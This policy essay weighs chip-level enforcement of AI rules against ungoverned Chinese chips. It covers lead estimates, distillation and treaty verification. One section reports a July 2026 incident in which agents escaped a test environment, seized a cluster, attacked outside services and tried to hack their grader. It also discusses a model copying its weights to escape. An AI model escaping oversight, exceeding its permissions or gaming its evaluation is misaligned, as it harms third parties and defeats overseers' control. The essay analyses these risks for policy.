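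The effort needed to defeat the ten-thousandth chip would be more informative than the effort needed to defeat one. If a laboratory needed three weeks and expensive equipment for every chip, the mechanism could hold up well against a developer that had to evade it on a whole cluster. But the mechanism would fail, however strong the enclosure, if the testers found a firmware flaw that worked on all the chips at once. For tamper-evident designs, a separate group of inspectors should examine a mix of altered and untouched chips without knowing which were which, so that Congress would know how often they missed an attack.

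The developer's engineers should also run the mechanism on a working cluster for several months to measure false alarms, slower training and extra repairs. All this would have to happen quickly, because Nvidia introduces a new data-centre design every one to two years, and a certificate that took two years to obtain would cover a chip that developers were already replacing. O'Gara and colleagues point out that frequent replacement helps the regulator in one way, because each new generation can fix the flaws that attackers found in the last, so the attackers have to start again.

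## Which risks fall if Chinese chips stay outside the regime

Even hardware that passed all these tests would govern only the chips that contained it, and Chinese companies would go on making and using chips without it. Whether Western controls would still be useful depends on where a particular harm starts, though many people conclude that they would be pointless. A rule for American developers can prevent an accident in an American data centre whatever chips Chinese companies use, but it can do much less about an accident at a Chinese developer or a thief who runs a stolen model on Chinese chips.

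### Loss of control at a Western developer

According to IFP, many copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that nobody had asked them to attack these targets, and that agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests.

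Loss of control can therefore begin at a leading Western company, on machines that a Western government could regulate and with no Chinese developer involved. The damage in July was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's judgement, though IFP also expects the danger to grow if AI systems doing AI research improve models faster than companies can learn to monitor them.

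Rules could require developers to secure their test environments, give evaluators access and hold back a model that behaved this way. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research.

Chip-level enforcement would have added little in July. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, so a cap on training compute wouldn't have applied, and their work would have looked like ordinary inference on a meter. An off-switch held by an outside party might be more useful against models that have seized a cluster, but only if someone knows when to use it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If operating licences had lasted a week, the regulator could easily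 have renewed the cluster's licence before then.

Ungoverned chips add to the risk of losing control of a model mainly by giving it somewhere to escape to. A model that copied its own weights to a server with Chinese chips could keep running there even after OpenAI had shut down all its own machines. Encrypting the weights would make it harder for a model to escape, as it would for a person to steal them, and is probably the most useful thing hardware can do to reduce this risk.

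### Misuse, theft and open weights

Some harm comes from customers, such as a criminal who uses an American model to break into a hospital's computers. Rules can require developers to test for dangerous abilities, train the model to refuse some requests and limit who gets the full version. IFP thinks such restrictions reduce the risk only temporarily, because Chinese and open-weight models reach the same level about eight months later. It estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left defenders about four months to prepare.

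The delay helps if software companies use it to fix flaws. According to IFP, AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months, so it triples in eight, and defenders with the newest models would have a considerable advantage over criminals with older ones. A few months would help less against biological weapons, because attackers mostly need knowledge while defenders need factories and equipment. Chip-level enforcement adds almost nothing in either case, because a meter or licence can't distinguish a criminal's request from anyone else's.

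Ungoverned chips matter most when someone steals the weights. Encrypting the weights still protects them if Chinese chips stay outside the regime, but blocking stolen models on governed chips does not, since the thief can run them on Chinese chips. Theft also affects the other risks in this section, because a single download could give a Chinese developer several months of American progress.

The same limit applies to open-weight models. Congress could forbid American developers to publish a very capable model, but most leading Chinese companies publish theirs. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Fortune report that Chinese open models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, more than American ones. The benefit of an American ban would therefore be limited to whatever the best American open model could do that the best Chinese one couldn't.

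Hardware could extend such a ban, because governed chips could block Chinese models as well as American ones. But this would mainly affect lawful users. Kumari names Airbnb and Siemens among the companies experimenting with Chinese models. Those companies would comply with the ban, while a criminal could rent or buy chips that don't block the models.

### Secret projects and rivalry between companies

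A Western developer could also gain dangerous power by keeping its best model to itself. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their most capable models internally for months. IFP worries about a risk it calls speculative: if AI systems took over most research, the gap between a company's private model and everyone else's could grow large enough to give the company great economic power, or a decisive advantage in hacking or persuasion.

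Chinese chips hardly matter to the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, because the company would use its own clusters, and China is too short of chips to offer it a secret cluster of the same size. Lawmakers have started to address internal use directly. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the FRONTIER Act would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on internal models shown to be capable of substantially speeding up AI research.

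A meter on the chip would add more protection against concentrated power than against any other risk, because its signed counts could expose a large training run that a company had left out of its own logs. The counts would be much less useful for discovering what staff did with a finished model. An off-switch could increase the risk, since a government that controlled it would have power over every developer at once, so chips that only report are a better choice for anyone who mainly fears concentrated power.

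Rivalry among Western developers makes all of these risks worse, because each company fears losing customers if it is cautious. Common rules relieve that pressure whatever chips China uses, as long as the main competitors are Western, as they have been so far. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would necessarily gain the revenue that American companies lost in a slowdown.

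Amodei says some agreements to limit the pace of progress would be legally difficult without government support, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he wants an exemption from antitrust law. A statute alone would solve this legal problem. Hardware could then make each company more confident about its rivals' compute totals, but embedded evaluators would still have to check whether a rival had cut its safety tests short.

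### Danger from Chinese models

A Chinese developer could lose control of its model or release one that helps criminals. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reports a claim by Z.ai, a Chinese company, that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the result, and the test covers only one kind of hacking skill. But the result suggests that dangerous abilities can reach the public soon after an American company decides to withhold them.

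Functions in Western chips can't restrain a model running on Chinese ones. They might restrain Chinese developers that smuggle American chips or rent them abroad, but that is a reason for export controls and location checks, and would not require metering chips in American data centers. Rules for Western developers affect Chinese models only indirectly, by changing how quickly the frontier advances and what Chinese companies can copy from it.

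Chinese companies already copy American AI extensively. The Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a September report in which Anthropic said five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

### How large the lead is

If Chinese developers overtook American ones, many of the most dangerous models would come from companies outside the regime. The American lead is usually measured as the time a Chinese model takes to match an American one.

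| Estimate | Chinese lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as cited by ChinaTalk | About 7 months | Average gap, dated by public release |
| IFP | About 8 months | Past trends for Chinese and open-weight models |
| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months | Scores on dozens of tests |
| Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 months | Judgement of unnamed researchers |
| David Sacks, as cited by 80,000 Hours | 6 to 9 months | Statement by President Trump's former AI adviser |

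ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because American companies delay their releases while Chinese ones tend to hurry theirs. For ordinary work, though, the lead may matter less than these figures suggest. Kumari cites data from Larridin, an AI measurement company, indicating that some Chinese models could handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks the company tracks at around a fifth of the cost. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks, which probably matter most for frontier risk.

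Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping large-scale distillation and evasion of export controls. This is a forecast, and Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

### Why the lead limits a slowdown

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

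If the lead is seven months, China's speed doesn't change, and American developers slow to half their usual speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months' worth of progress, so they gain seven months for safety work. A complete halt would also gain them seven months, but would use up the lead twice as fast. A milder slowdown lasts longer but doesn't gain more time, so on these assumptions they can't get the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

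Many American officials therefore reject any slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report that Kumari cites. Sacks says that with a lead of six to nine months, every month counts. If AI gives a lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first, even a small chance of losing the lead could outweigh a large reduction in accidents.

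In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down couldn't say how large it had to be. Without a number, "get ahead first" can justify postponing regulation forever. She also thinks people exaggerate China's other advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

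Chip-level enforcement itself would barely shorten America's lead over China. ChinaTalk relays an IFP estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of 13 months. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, each adds 3.25 months. A 3 percent loss of capacity, which Petrie and colleagues estimated for encrypting the links between chips, would then shorten the lead by about four days. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that independent audits and location checks for chips might cost "another 1%", but says this is a guess made without knowing the details.

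A limit on compute for research would shorten the lead more. On the same assumption, halving that compute would shorten it by about three months. Cutting the compute by nine-tenths would reduce the 13-month lead to a little over two months, not counting any gains Chinese developers made by copying. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, which fits the smaller cut much better than the larger one.

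### Whether an American slowdown slows China

Lifland and colleagues argue that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse American algorithms and weights to steal.

The argument depends on how developers now improve their models. According to the Hindustan Times, American companies spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In these techniques, a model tries many solutions and learns from the few that work. A Chinese developer can train its own model on the successful answers, a method called distillation, without spending computing power on all the failed attempts. In one study, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples produced by the company's strongest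 model. Because the stronger model was also Chinese, the study is evidence of how well distillation works in general rather than of how much Chinese developers gain from American models.

IFP estimates that China's shortage of compute should make it lag by 13 months, but that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them, ChinaTalk reports. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The two figures may not be independent, since Khan has co-written IFP's work on pacing AI. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies also benefit because they can wait for American companies to prove that a technique works, and can buy training data and practice environments a few months later for a fraction of the original price.

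If a slowdown in America reduced Chinese developers to three-quarters of their usual speed, the seven-month lead in the earlier example would last 28 months instead of 14. American developers would gain 14 months for safety work, which meets the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. The three-quarters figure is invented, and nobody has measured how much Chinese developers would slow.

Chinese companies are seven months behind, so they might not slow down straight away. They could keep learning from existing American models long after American progress had slowed, and the American lead could shrink to almost nothing before copying stopped being useful. Overtaking would be harder because they would then have to find the next advances themselves. Zvi, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly doubts that China would push the frontier very far. This should reassure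 people who fear a Chinese lead, but not those who think America needs to keep a margin over China.

Chinese developers could also come to depend less on American models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying can help a company catch up but not overtake. Other developers may have to stop distilling too if American defences hold. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk notes that users can still see many of a coding model's actions, including the files it edits and the tests it runs. Effective defences would lengthen the American lead, but they would also weaken Lifland and colleagues' argument, because a company that can't copy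 American models loses less when those models improve more slowly.

The effect on China also depends on the rule. ChinaTalk considers a rule that would delay model releases for six months of extra testing. If China gains about six months by copying American models, losing access to new ones for that long might leave the balance unchanged. But American companies could keep using those models internally and building better ones. A release delay therefore seems safest for the American lead, but it does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI or of a secret accumulation of power inside a company. Limits on research address those risks more directly but threaten the lead more.

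### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the world faces 100 units of AI risk this year, of which 80 come from governed Western developers. A regime of rules and chip-level enforcement prevents a quarter of those, or 20 units. It also raises the other 20 units by a tenth, or 2 units, because Chinese developers gain influence and some foreign customers switch to Chinese chips. Risk falls by 18 units overall.

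If only 40 units start at governed developers, the regime prevents 10 and adds 6 to the remaining 60, for a net fall of 4. The gain disappears when governed developers start with about 29 units, and below that the regime adds more than it prevents. A shift of the frontier to China could therefore erase the regime's benefit even if the regime worked as designed.

The hardware's contribution is the difference between enforcing the rules with it and having auditors enforce the same rules without it. Suppose that enforcement with the hardware would prevent a quarter of the governed risk and raise outside risk by a tenth, while auditors without it would prevent a fifth of the governed risk and raise outside risk by a twentieth.

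| Risk starting at governed developers | Net fall with auditors alone | Net fall with auditors and chips | Added by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 50 units | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 40 units | 5 | 4 | −1 |

With 40 units, the regime is still worth having but would be better without the chips. All these numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on the assumed effect on outside risk. If the regime lowered that risk by a tenth because Chinese developers had less to copy, risk with chips would fall by a net 22 units in the first case and 16 in the last.

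The example also treats all units of risk as equally bad, which some people would dispute. Someone who thought Chinese leadership in AI was the worst outcome would give more weight to risk from outside the regime. If they gave it three times the weight, the increase of 6 in the last case would count as 18, and the regime would do harm overall.

### Preparing for an agreement with China

Supporters can reply that Chinese chips need not stay outside the regime forever. Belfield describes a route from domestic rules to international ones, in which an international agency would help countries align their rules and later inspect data centres. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then stop states without certified rules from importing advanced chips. The agreement would begin with an identity number and a registry entry for each chip, then add random audits and finally functions built into the chips.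 Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

Domestic use would give engineers experience of false alarms, repairs and attempted evasion on real clusters. It would also put working mechanisms into American data centres before negotiations began, so that a treaty wouldn't be delayed for several years while companies replaced their chips. IFP wants government and industry to form a consortium to speed up this work. The consortium would share test hardware among research teams and build a pilot data centre whose workloads outsiders could verify, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat the checks. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training cluster.

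*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that countries can't yet verify rules about computation in each other's data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. The conclusion assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites and that treaties may have to cover secret military work. One scheme in the paper would require purpose-built verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides had checked. Sensitive records could be analysed there without either government reading them.

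The hardware in that scheme would have to meet a much higher standard than a domestic meter. Chinese officials, unlike an American regulator, couldn't question an American company's engineers or prosecute its executives. Under a treaty, they would also be checking the American government, which might hold the domestic system's signing keys and could order an American chipmaker to help it cheat. Chinese officials might therefore distrust a reading that satisfies the Commerce Department, and American officials would distrust a Chinese meter for the same reasons.

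The installed governed chips would also all be on one side, since China would have none of its own. Chips in declared American data centres could not reveal an undeclared cluster in either country. IFP would leave the search for hidden data centres to intelligence agencies, which would use satellite images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

Some limits may be impossible to verify even with trustworthy hardware. Amodei has proposed several levels of agreement with China, from a ban on particular dangerous uses to a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. The New Indian Express objects that arms-control treaties restricted things that outsiders could detect. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which nobody could reliably detect from a distance, and later agreements capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where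 an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. A domestic trial could at least show whether inspectors with full access can measure the speed of self-improvement. If they can't, inspectors enforcing a treaty would have little chance of doing so.

China would also need a reason to sign. Noahpinion argues that it would be more likely to cooperate if the United States were comfortably ahead, which favors preserving the lead while the technology matures. The New Indian Express draws the opposite lesson from a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, a lagging country stops trying to exploit the leader's pause when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and restricting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. Sharing evidence about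 incidents like the one in July might therefore do more to persuade China to sign a treaty than installing meters in Texas would.

Work on domestic enforcement would be easier to reuse for a treaty if engineers put the meter in a separate unit with a published design, which Chinese specialists could take apart and help build. An American regulator that only wanted to check American companies would have little reason to pay for this.
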